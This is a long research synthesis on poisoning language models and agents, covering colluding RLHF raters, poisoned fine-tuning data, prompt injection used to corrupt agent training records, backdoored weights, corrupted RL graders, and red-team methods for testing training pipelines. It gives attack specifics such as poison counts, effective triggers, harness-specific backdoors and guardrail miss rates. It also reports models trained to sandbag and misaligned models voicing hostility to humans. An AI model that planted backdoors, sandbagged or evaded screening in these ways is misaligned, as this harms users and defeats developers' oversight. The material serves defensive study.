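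Multiple-choice questions made the attack look stronger than it was. When the researchers asked open questions, the false claims did not appear even with 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. It appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 malicious ratings, perhaps because the model could already write it. For the coding assistant described earlier, this result would be more worrying than the one about the invented animal.

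The training method also mattered. Most of these results come from a method that learns from single ratings. With DPO, the reported rates were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but the figures for the invented animal suggest that DPO was much less vulnerable here.

Ratings can also corrupt a model's training without an organised attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised answers that broke the model's safety rules. A developer who treated all praise as a sign of quality would train the model to repeat such answers. Companies may filter such ratings in ways outsiders can't see, but their own red teams could submit ratings from test accounts and count how many reach the training set.

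### What if 10% of annotators collude?

Suppose that 10% of annotators work together, the platform assigns items at random, and the majority decides each label. With three votes per item, the colluders control an item if they hold at least two of them:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

With five votes they need at least three:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

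Both results are above 0.5%. To control 0.5% of the items, the colluders would need to make up about 4% of annotators if each item gets three votes, or 8% if it gets five. With one vote per item they would need only 0.5%, and Rando and Tramèr note that a single annotator labelled each comparison in the Anthropic dataset. Hershkovitz suggests that 3% to 5% of annotators acting together could significantly alter a model. With three votes per item, they would control between 0.3% and 0.7% of the items. His estimate extrapolates from studies of unreliable workers, though, so it isn't independent evidence that such an attack would work.

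These figures are only roughly comparable with the 0.5% experiment, partly because random assignment gives the colluders random items. In the DPO experiment, random poisoning had little effect at 1% and a clear effect at 4%, and 2.8% falls between the two. Colluders also can't add a trigger to a prompt by voting. Without a trigger, they would need to control 25% of the comparisons, and with three votes per comparison, that would take about a third of all annotators.

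But the calculation may also underestimate the colluders' effect, because it assumes that every honest annotator votes against them. If each honest annotator instead has a 30% chance of preferring the attackers' answer, that answer would win about 22% of three-person votes without collusion and 31% with it. The colluders would then change the result for about 9% of items rather than 2.8%. Many of these would be close calls, where a changed label might do less damage.

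### The missing test of a live platform

No one appears to have published a red team exercise on a live labelling interface. Checco and colleagues came closest, but they tested their attack on old records to avoid disrupting a real job. They measured whether workers could pass the checks, but did not train a model on the resulting labels. The poisoning experiments did train models, but they started with corrupted data already in place.

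Nobody has published the share of deliberately false labels that get past review and into the training set. If colluders falsely labelled 2.8% of the items and reviewers caught nine in ten of those labels, only 0.28% of the items would still be mislabelled, and an attack that relied on random items would probably fail. If reviewers caught almost none, the attack might work. The existing research gives companies a good reason to measure this share, but it doesn't show how vulnerable their own labelling is.

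In a live test, the team would have to record every false label and remove it before training. It would also have to protect honest workers, who could lose pay or access to work if disagreeing with the testers lowered their agreement scores.

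## How can fine-tuning data and borrowed models be corrupted?

In one experiment, training a customer service agent on 100 poisoned examples and about 4,000 clean ones made it leak people's personal details almost every time a trigger appeared. An attacker who publishes a whole model has an easier job, because they can poison as much of its training data as they like.

Fine-tuning data is a more direct way to change a model's behaviour than pretraining text. Hu and colleagues poisoned only pretraining text and needed about half a million documents before their agents reliably ran a malicious command. A fine-tuning example can show the model the exact action in the format the finished agent will use. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller, so each example has more influence on the model. The smaller size gives an attacker only a limited advantage, because earlier experiments found that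 backdoors depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, and a developer with 4,000 examples could have someone read them all. Fine-tuning is also followed by less training that could weaken the poison. When a customer does the last round of fine-tuning, the developer's safety training is already over.

### How many poisoned examples does it take?

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors in agents in three ways. They poisoned the fine-tuning data directly, poisoned the websites and tools from which a developer collects such data, and supplied a base model that already had a backdoor. Each backdoor was designed to make the agent send the user's private information to an attacker's server.

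The experiments used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent serves customers of an online shop or an airline and uses software tools to look up and change their orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The clean training data for the shop was about 4,000 conversations that a larger model had handled successfully. For the websites, it was 45,000 single steps, each pairing a page with the action an agent took there.

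With 100 poisoned conversations in the shop data, the agent leaked information in 97% of test tasks that contained the trigger. With 80 it did so in 1%, and with 40 it never did. On the websites, 225 poisoned steps were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 produced the leak in 99% of tasks. A red team that planted only 80 poisoned conversations in the shop data and saw almost no leaks could wrongly conclude that the pipeline was safe.

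Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned conversations, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked information in 47% of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all did so in more than 99%. The kind of trigger mattered more than model size. On the websites, at a poison rate of 5%, a natural-language trigger worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of similar length worked only 8% of the time. The poisoned agents also completed their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a performance test would not reveal the poisoning.

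However, the test tasks closely resembled the training data, since the agents met new requests at the same shop or new tasks on the same websites. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in unfamiliar surroundings. They fine-tuned two coding models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 records of correctly solved programming tasks plus a varying number of poisoned records. Then they placed the trigger in five public software projects that the models had not trained on.

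With about 240 poisoned records, one for every ten clean ones, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never in the unfamiliar projects. With one for every four, it worked at least 86% of the time on familiar tasks and between 33% and 63% of the time in the unfamiliar projects. Raising the rate in those projects to between 84% and 95% took one for every two, or about 1,200 poisoned records. An outsider contributing to someone else's dataset could hardly add that many unnoticed. The two teams used different models and training methods, so the unfamiliar projects may not explain the whole gap between 100 examples and 1,200. But a count from one benchmark is a poor guide to how many examples an attacker would need elsewhere.

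### Poisoning the websites an agent learns from

Developers increasingly collect training data for agents without human demonstrators. They let a large "teacher" model use websites and tools, record what it does, and train a smaller "student" model on the records. An attacker can corrupt these records without access to the dataset by placing a prompt injection (instructions aimed at an AI model rather than its user) on a page or in a tool that the teacher will use. If the teacher follows the instructions, the malicious action is recorded as though it were part of the task.

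Boisvert and colleagues simulated this on both benchmarks. In the shop, one of the tools returned the attacker's instructions along with its normal output. On the websites, copies of Llama 3.1 70B explored pages that contained hidden text. Another copy inferred each record's goal, and yet another discarded the records that made little sense. The poisoned records that passed both checks supplied 1,242 of the 54,000 training steps. In the shop data, 200 of the 4,000 conversations were poisoned. After training, the student obeyed the injected instructions in 100% of shop tasks and about 92% of website tasks.

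The trigger in this experiment was the injected text itself, so the researchers tested whether the attack was more than ordinary prompt injection by showing the same text to the students before fine-tuning. Those students obeyed it 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the websites, less often than after fine-tuning, so training did make them more vulnerable. Some of the increase may have come from a general improvement at following instructions, which could also make an agent better at following an attacker's. On the websites, the student completed under 1% of its normal tasks before fine-tuning and 16% afterwards. A student trained only on clean records would be a fairer comparison.

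The researchers also chose how often the injected text appeared in the teacher's input. For a real attacker, that would depend on how many of the pages or tools they controlled. A pipeline red team could measure this by putting harmless instructions on a few test pages and counting how many reach the training set.

### Can a developer screen out the poison?

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which are trained to flag harmful content, on the poisoned datasets. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned items the guardrail caught, then the share of clean items it wrongly flagged.

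| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, websites | Direct poisoning, shop | Poisoned websites | Poisoned shop tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

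Most of these results are little better than guessing, and several are worse. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half the clean shop conversations because customers had given their addresses and card numbers. The researchers blame a lack of context. Sending data to a web address is normal for an agent and malicious only if the user didn't ask for it.

AprielGuard did much better on the poisoned websites, but it would still have missed about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned steps. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for an attack, since 225 had a measurable effect in the direct poisoning experiment. That is less certain than they suggest, because 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and the attack worked reliably at 454, the next number they report. Their argument is stronger for the shop, where the best guardrail would have missed 158 poisoned conversations, well above the 100 that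 had worked. But a filter that misses this much can still be useful. AprielGuard would have raised about 860 alerts on the website data with no false alarms, so any developer who looked at them should have realized that someone had tampered with the data.

Guardrails that monitored the finished agent at work didn't help much either. The team also had OpenAI's GPT-5 models judge each action, with erratic results. On the websites, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action without a false alarm, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, caught 88% there but also flagged 59% of harmless cases.

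### Borrowing a model that has a backdoor

People who download a model usually can't see what data it learned from. Microsoft distinguishes malware in a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model, from a backdoor in its weights. Ordinary malware scanners can look for malware in the files, but a learned backdoor contains no malicious program for them to find.

To test whether further training removes a backdoor, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean data. For τ-Bench they used up to 5,000 clean examples, only 70 of them from the airline tasks on which they tested the agent. For the websites they used a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned. The agents' normal performance improved at first, but the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on the websites. The poison rates were very high, at 50% and 25%. Backdoors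 planted at lower rates might not last as well, but someone who publishes a poisoned model has no reason to use a lower rate.

Some defences look for backdoors in the weights themselves. Boisvert and colleagues tested one called Watch the Weights, which finds the main ways fine-tuning changed a model and flags tasks that activate those changes unusually strongly. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on the websites, which made it useless in practice. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples they used to set its baseline for normal use, which differed too much from the agents' real work.

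In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also co-wrote *Kerkoporta*, which gives detailed results for an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it.

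In *Kerkoporta*, the planted actions were deleting the user's files, leaking the commands they typed, and giving the attacker remote access to their computer. Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, which might have put people off using them. Syros and colleagues then gave the models a little reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks. The smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks, which had fallen from 31% to 24% after the attack, rose to 36%. The backdoor still worked 96% of the time, compared with 95% before the extra training.

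The paper's claim that this step recovers most or all of the lost performance holds less well for the larger model. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, fell from 54% to 47% and stayed there. The score appears to recover only if one excludes attempts that ran out of time. A company that compared this model with the original would therefore have some reason for suspicion, though not evidence of a backdoor.

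The backdoored models also mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, where a reviewer could notice it. When the researchers removed that reasoning from the poisoned examples, the attack almost never worked in unfamiliar projects. But they cite other research in which models' written reasoning did not reveal such behaviour, so reviewers can't rely on it to expose a backdoor.

The software the testers use also matters. A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Syros and colleagues made a version of the backdoor that worked only in one harness. It succeeded 95% of the time there in the larger model, and never in another harness. Testers who used a different harness from their customers would have missed it even if they had known the trigger.

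An attacker can also change a borrowed model without poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes how to do this by reprogramming neurons that are inactive on ordinary text. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, but advanced AI agents can find the unusual edits. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. A perfect record of the training data would not reveal such an attack. A company using a borrowed model would also need to check that the weights it downloaded are the ones the developer produced, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints.

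### When the customer supplies the data

Customers of an online fine-tuning service choose the training examples, so a customer might be an attacker trying to remove the model's refusals. A customer might also be the victim of someone else's attack. For example, if a bank fine-tunes a model on transcripts from its help desk, anyone who has written to the help desk has contributed to the training data, and it may be that neither the bank nor the provider has read what they wrote.

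An attack through such a service can be small. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A provider can screen the examples, test the resulting model and refuse to release it, but it often won't know what the customer wants the model to do. An example in which an agent sends account details to a web address could be an attack or part of the bank's ordinary business. The guardrails in *Malice in Agentland* failed to make this kind of distinction. The bank knows which addresses are its own, but it can't inspect the weights for signs of tampering if the provider keeps them.

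The provider and the bank could therefore each test something the other can't. The provider's red team could submit poisoned datasets from test accounts and count how many the service accepts. The bank's red team could send the help desk a few harmless canary messages and check whether they appear in the file the bank is about to upload. Neither test would be expensive, and the bank's wouldn't require training a model.

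### Altering tasks and graders

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can target the tasks or the grader, the program that scores the model's attempts. Syros and colleagues used between 100 and 200 programming tasks from public collections. Each task had instructions, a prepared computer environment and a grader, and an attacker could alter any of these.

Their training method has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores:

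Advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts at that task

Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat the others. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so the two that passed have an advantage of +0.75 and the six that failed have an advantage of −0.25. If an attacker changed the grader to pass only the two attempts that contain a security flaw, the model would learn to write that flaw, even though nobody had put a flawed program in the training data. A reviewer who read only the instructions would see a reasonable request.

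The formula also limits what the attacker can do. If none of the attempts contains the flaw, they all get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. A corrupted grader can therefore strengthen a behaviour the model already shows occasionally, but it can't easily teach the model a strange new response to a trigger. An attacker might get around this by planting the behaviour during fine-tuning and then using the grader to reinforce it.

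The formula also helps explain why ordinary reinforcement learning left the backdoor in *Kerkoporta* intact. Normal tasks wouldn't contain the trigger, so the malicious response would never appear for the grader to penalise. Boisvert and colleagues expected this. They add that even if the malicious action did appear, a grader that checks only whether the agent finished the job might reward it. They suggest also scoring the intermediate steps, but didn't test this.

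Those results concern uncorrupted tasks and graders. Much less evidence exists about corrupted ones, and nobody appears to have established how many tasks an attacker would need to alter. With only 200 tasks, a single task is 0.5% of the set, and the model attempts it repeatedly. A red team could investigate this by altering a few graders in a copy of the pipeline and training a proxy model. A quicker first test would be to give each grader a program with a known security flaw and see whether the program passes. That would catch carelessly written graders as well as corrupted ones, and the careless ones are probably more common.

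### Broad harm from narrow data

Fine-tuning data can do damage even when no one has attacked it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Because the training examples covered only one narrow task, a reviewer who read them all could have found the security flaws without guessing what else the models would learn.

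The same can happen with models whose weights are not public. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* used the same insecure code to make a misaligned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which then passed its misalignment to other models through lists of numbers. A fine-tuning provider might well accept a file of working but insecure programs, since many customers upload code and code is often insecure.

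This matters for the coding assistant described earlier, whose developer trains it on code from public repositories. Some of that code will have security flaws because the programmers were careless. Betley and colleagues trained their models specifically to write insecure code, whereas scraped code is a mixture, so their result doesn't show that the assistant will become hostile to humans. But the developer should ask the fine-tuned model about more than programming. A red team that plants flawed code in a proxy model's data should do the same, or it may underestimate the harm.

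Output red teaming is more likely to find this problem than to find a backdoor, because the bad behaviour can appear in ordinary conversation without a secret phrase. The cause is harder to find. A company whose coding assistant talks about enslaving people would probably search the training data for text on that subject and might find none.

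## How would a red team test a pipeline, step by step?

A red team would plant harmless material in an isolated copy of the pipeline, run the company's usual checks on that material, and train a small model on whatever gets through. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. Two proposals from 2026 go further and describe repeated contests between attackers and defenders.

### Choosing an attacker

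The team first lists every source of training data and everyone who could change it. For the coding assistant described earlier, the list might look like this.

| Source | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | Its developer, and anyone who wrote text in its training data |
| Scraped code | Anyone who publishes a repository |
| Ratings of suggestions | Contractors, people using their accounts, and whoever writes the instructions |
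| Examples that train the data filter | The filter's engineers, and the people who wrote the examples |
| Finished training file | Employees with access to storage, and intruders |

Next, the team picks one attacker to imitate. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider governments, insiders, terrorist groups, and AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend. They think governments are the most likely attackers. They also expect outsiders to attack mainly through pretraining data, because most later training data comes from private sources. The coding assistant is an exception because its developer fine-tunes it on code that strangers published.

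The team then writes down how many items this attacker can add and at what stage, what the attacker knows about the filters, and whether they can see the results and try again. It has to do this before the test, because otherwise a team that fails could keep giving itself more access until something worked.

A referee can enforce the limits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another team tried to identify them. To win outright, the second team had to be at least 90% confident that each of these models was underperforming on purpose, and at most 50% confident of this for every other model. A pipeline test also needs a rule against false alarms, because a filter that rejected everything would catch all the poison. Some of the datasets that defenders check should therefore contain no poison.

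### Planting something harmless

If the red team taught a model to write insecure code, or to run an attacker's commands as in the attacks Minnich and colleagues describe, it would leave the company with a dangerous model. The team therefore needs to teach the model a harmless behavior instead, such as the switch from English to German that Souly and colleagues used.

The stand-in should be about as hard to learn as the real behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models learned this slowly. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained under matched conditions, worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 samples. A red team that tested only a simple backdoor would overestimate how easily an attacker could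 plant such a loyalty.

For the coding assistant, the stand-in could be writing correct but needlessly slow code whenever a rare phrase appears. The model would have to find a different slow solution for each program, much as it would have to write a different security flaw into each one. But a security scanner is not designed to reject slow code, so the team needs a separate batch of files with real flaws to test the scanner. The team deletes these files before anyone trains on them.

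The red team should do all of this on separate computers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using a replica of the pipeline and representative saved models, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. They concede that a replica is less realistic and aren't confident that it is realistic enough.

Research material has already contaminated a production model by accident. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early version of the model that sometimes referred to a chicken company researchers had invented for an experiment. About 150,000 published transcripts from the experiment had ended up in the pretraining data, without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Corrective training removed most, but not all, of the behaviour, and Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment.

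Those transcripts came from a public release, so isolating the test computers would not have kept them out. A red team that published its planted files could cause the same problem in someone else's model. Anthropic now labels the transcripts it releases with canary strings, which are machine-readable markers that help developers exclude those transcripts. A red team can't put such markers in its planted files during a test, because a filter could look for them. It has to keep a separate list of what it planted.

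### Testing the filters and records

The company then runs its normal filters and reviews without telling the reviewers which files the red team planted. The red team records the stage at which each planted file is removed. If the company discards a file as a duplicate, that doesn't show that anyone can recognise poison.

Canary samples are a narrower test that uses known bad items. If one gets through, Banerjee and Aarne would suspect that someone has compromised the filter. A new kind of poison, by contrast, might get past a filter that is working as designed. A company can plant canaries regularly in its real pipeline if it can reliably remove any that the filter misses. The filter's engineers shouldn't know which items are canaries, because someone who had weakened the filter could make sure it still caught those.

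A small number of canaries proves little. If a filter catches all n of them, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

With 20 canaries, the filter could still be missing up to 14% of such items. With 300, that limit falls to 1%. These limits apply only to poison that resembles the canaries.

The red team should test provenance records separately. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record a stable web address and time for scraped data, and which model generated each piece of synthetic data. The red team could give a planted file a false origin and see whether anyone notices. It could also pick one file from the finished dataset and ask the engineers to find everything else from the same source. If they can't, finding one poisoned file in a real attack wouldn't help them remove the rest. But even a perfect record shows only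 where a file came from, and the source may be malicious.

An attacker could also target the filter. Banerjee and Aarne describe swapping it for a less accurate version, or tampering with its development to make it unreliable. They recommend that several people approve every update and that each update be recorded in a tamper-proof log. The red team can test these controls by installing a weakened filter in the replica and checking whether the approval process, the log or the canaries expose it. It can also add bad examples to the filter's training data. Outsiders might be able to do this too if the filter is trained on public text, as Olmo 3's quality scorer was.

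### Can a small model stand in for the full-size one?

The red team can rarely afford to train a full-size model, so it trains smaller proxy models. One is trained on the data that got through the checks, and another on the same data without the planted files. A third is trained with all the planted files put back, to measure how much difference the filters made. Planting a simple backdoor that has worked in earlier experiments also helps, because if the proxy doesn't learn even that, its failure to learn the main stand-in proves very little.

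Some evidence suggests that results carry over from small models to larger ones. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents at every model size tested. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted appeared in about 70% of test conversations in each of their models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

But the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues and the data leak that Boisvert and colleagues planted both worked much less often in the smallest model than in larger ones, so testing a small proxy would have been falsely reassuring. A company should therefore worry if the proxy learns the poison, but take little comfort if it doesn't.

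Training settings can also distort the results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that when developers use small proxy models to choose between datasets, slight changes in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, could reverse which dataset looked better. A very low learning rate largely solved the problem. Across 23 datasets, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model trained this way correlated above 0.95 with those from a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

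Wang and colleagues studied general data quality, and their solution of lowering the proxy model's learning rate could hide a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they lowered the learning rate. A red team should therefore keep its settings close to those of the real run. It should also give the proxy model as many planted files as would survive in the full dataset, rather than scaling the number down with the training data.

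### Measuring the result

The team tests each model on prompts with the trigger, without it, and with a similar phrase that shouldn't activate the backdoor. It needs the clean proxy for comparison because ordinary models sometimes show the same behaviour. For example, when Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor full details of the loyalty, their smallest model behaved loyally in 40% of 20 audits, but the original model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

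The scoring needs checking as well. Lamerton and Roger used another AI model to judge their main test conversations, and it agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases. In the other five, it wrongly labelled the conversation as showing loyal behaviour.

The company could then find that its checks blocked the poison, as a standard quality filter did in *Winter Soldier* (2025). The researchers had planted a harmless behaviour through pretraining data, and the filter rated every poisoned item as low quality. But they hadn't tried to disguise the poison, so the filter might not stop an attacker who did.

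The poison may also enter the training data without the model learning it, as happened with 100 gibberish documents. This is less reassuring than the pipeline blocking the poison, since the attacker might succeed with more documents or against a larger model.

The model may instead learn the behaviour, and an audit may detect it before release. The company would still have to pay for retraining. Whether an audit detects the behaviour depends on what the auditors know. Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing whom the model favours and when. A real auditor would usually start at one of the lower levels. If the model learns the behaviour and nobody detects it, the poisoned model would have reached customers.

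### Cleaning up afterwards

The team should delete every poisoned model rather than try to repair it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which test teams built clean and backdoored models for others to tell apart. It concludes that repair can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. Discarding a valuable model is often impractical, as the review notes, but proxy models are cheap enough to delete. TrojAI did little work on finding poison in datasets, so it is only a partial precedent for a pipeline test.

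The red team also has to report what it found. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to rank the problems by risk, fix them, and check that the fixes haven't created new ones. They call red teaming without these steps merely "performative". The follow-up test should include some new planted files, since engineers may have fixed only the weakness that let the old ones through.

### The coding assistant, with invented numbers

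The numbers in this example are invented. A company has scraped 2 million code files to train an assistant. Its red team imitates an outsider who can publish 40 repositories, knows nothing about the filters and gets one attempt. The team plants 600 files that teach the assistant to write slow code when a rare phrase appears. Separately, it plants 200 canaries with known security flaws. The scanner catches 196 of the canaries, the same number as last month, so it seems to be working normally.

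Deduplication removes 150 of the 600 planted files, and the quality filter removes another 180. The security scanner removes none. Reviewers then read a random 1% of the remaining files, including three planted ones, and approve them all. The 270 surviving planted files go to the proxy model. The checks removed 55% of the planted files but also 50% of the clean ones, so they were barely better than chance at detecting poison.

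The team trains three proxy models and gives each one 200 prompts of each kind. The table shows how often the models wrote slow code.

| Planted files in training (invented) | With trigger | Without trigger | With similar phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| The 270 that got through | 41% | 3% | 5% |
| All 600 | 88% | 4% | 6% |

The checks make the attack much weaker but don't stop it. The team then gives auditors two poisoned models and two clean ones. The auditors flag one of the clean models and neither of the poisoned ones, so this poison would have reached customers.

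The company responds by limiting how many files it accepts from new accounts. When the team repeats the attack, only 30 planted files get through, and the proxy behaves like the clean one. The limit also excludes 4% of the company's clean code. It wouldn't stop an attacker who had kept accounts open for years, so the next test should give the red team some accounts that old.

### Forethought's alternating contest

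Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) turns this kind of escalation into a research method. It is a self-described rough note and reports no experiments. It mainly concerns future AI systems that could do most AI research themselves, because one secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors. The author wants to start the research now so that defences are ready in time.

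The red team wins if its model avoids detection and then misbehaves in use. The difficulty depends on what the company has secured, and Forethought divides the possibilities into three plans.

| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

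The author suspects that leading AI companies are on Plan C. The developer of the coding assistant could record all the code it scrapes, but it has no record of the data used to train the base model it downloaded. It could therefore reach Plan A for its own training and at best Plan B for the base model's.

In a Plan A contest, the defenders choose the best available filters and audits and freeze them. The attackers try to get the most worrying behaviour they can past these defences. Forethought suggests starting with a password that removes a model's refusals, since this is the easiest attack. If the attackers fail, they get more access. They might first be allowed to insert large amounts of poison at any point in training, then to try repeatedly against the frozen defences, and then to inspect the model's internals partway through.

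Once an attack works, the attackers freeze it and the defenders improve their methods. If the defenders still can't win reliably, they receive a small advantage beyond Plan A, such as keeping their filter secret. The aim is to find the smallest advantage that lets them win. The attackers then take another turn.

A Plan B contest works in much the same way, but the defenders can't filter or search the training data. Forethought expects them to need more help, such as more computing power than the attackers or knowledge of which hidden goal to look for. The attackers should try to plant secret loyalties, since these could plausibly succeed. Under Plan C, an intruder could replace the deployed model with a disloyal one, and no machine learning technique would prevent it.

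Forethought would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. These percentages are one author's judgment. Forethought expects companies to adopt Plan A eventually, but Plan B would matter most if superhuman AI arrived within a few years.

Defenders may learn to beat only the attack they are facing. Forethought wants defences that also work against new attacks, so each contest should end with an attack the defenders haven't seen.

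### Who should know how the filter works?

Forethought treats a secret filter as an extra protection to add if needed. Banerjee and Aarne would keep filters secret from the start, because an attacker who knows how one works can keep adjusting the poison until it passes. They would also have separate teams build the different stages, so that no insider understands the whole system. They admit this slows the work, could make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few people who know everything.

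A red team can measure how much secrecy helps by having one group attack with the filter's code and another without it. If the group with the code gets far more poison through, the company has good reason to guard the code, and it should also treat those red teamers as a possible insider threat. If both groups do equally well, the company may gain more by letting more of its engineers examine and improve the filter.

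Secrecy probably wouldn't help against the attack that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed in *Phantom Transfer*. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, and they report that even a defender who knew exactly how they had planted the poison couldn't filter it out.

A company can also test its pipeline without showing the red team the code. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers in the TrojAI programme submitted their detectors, which the organisers ran on hidden test data. A company could do the reverse by having the red team submit poisoned files and telling the team only how many passed. Even that number would help the team adjust its next batch, so the company would have to limit the number of attempts.

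### A government-run exercise

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise such tests at leading AI companies. They model the proposal on Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The weaknesses it exposed helped bring about what became US Cyber Command.

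Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems, while private security firms assume they already have access and try to poison models in a replica pipeline. They separate the tasks because few teams are skilled at both. The disadvantage is that nobody would test the whole attack from beginning to end, so the private firms might assume a level of access that no intruder could get.

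One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could require participation from companies with large federal contracts or those it designates as critical infrastructure. The results would be classified to avoid helping real attackers. Companies would share only anonymous lessons, so customers wouldn't learn how a particular company had done.

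Banerjee and Aarne would first give the attackers full access, including knowledge of the defences, and then remove advantages in later rounds. Forethought does the opposite. Starting with full access quickly shows whether the defences can stop anyone, which may suit an exercise that companies agree to only occasionally. But attackers who read the filter's code in the first round will still know it in the second, so later rounds would need new attackers.

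Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test pretraining, because the poison has to survive all the later stages of training. If it survived in a real model and was hard to remove, the developer might have to start training again at enormous cost. A red team could instead resume training from a saved model, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, but that would cover only a small part of a full run. Zhang and colleagues propose planting harmless backdoors in real training runs, which would test the whole process, but Reese and colleagues have doubts about repair, which is a reason not to do this.

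## What do poisoning benchmarks measure?

Most poisoning benchmarks measure how easily a model learns a planted behaviour once the poison is in its training data. Few test whether a developer's filters would have kept the poison out, and hardly any let the attacker try again after seeing how a defence works.

### The usual scores

Besides the attack success rate, a benchmark needs at least two other scores for the model and two for any detector:

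- False activation rate = prompts without the trigger that produce the behaviour ÷ all prompts without the trigger
- Change in clean performance = the poisoned model's score on ordinary tasks − the score of a clean twin trained the same way without the poison
- Precision = poisoned items flagged ÷ all items flagged
- Recall = poisoned items flagged ÷ all poisoned items

The attack success rate alone can be misleading. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models, some of which comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of ten harmful requests without the trigger gets a harmful answer, assuming the requests are independent.

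| Model | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Chance of exposure in ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 64% | 1% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 23% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 45% | 99.7% |

The Olmo backdoor has the lowest attack success rate, but it is the only one likely to get past a quick test. An output red team would see within minutes that the other two models were unsafe, though not that they had backdoors.

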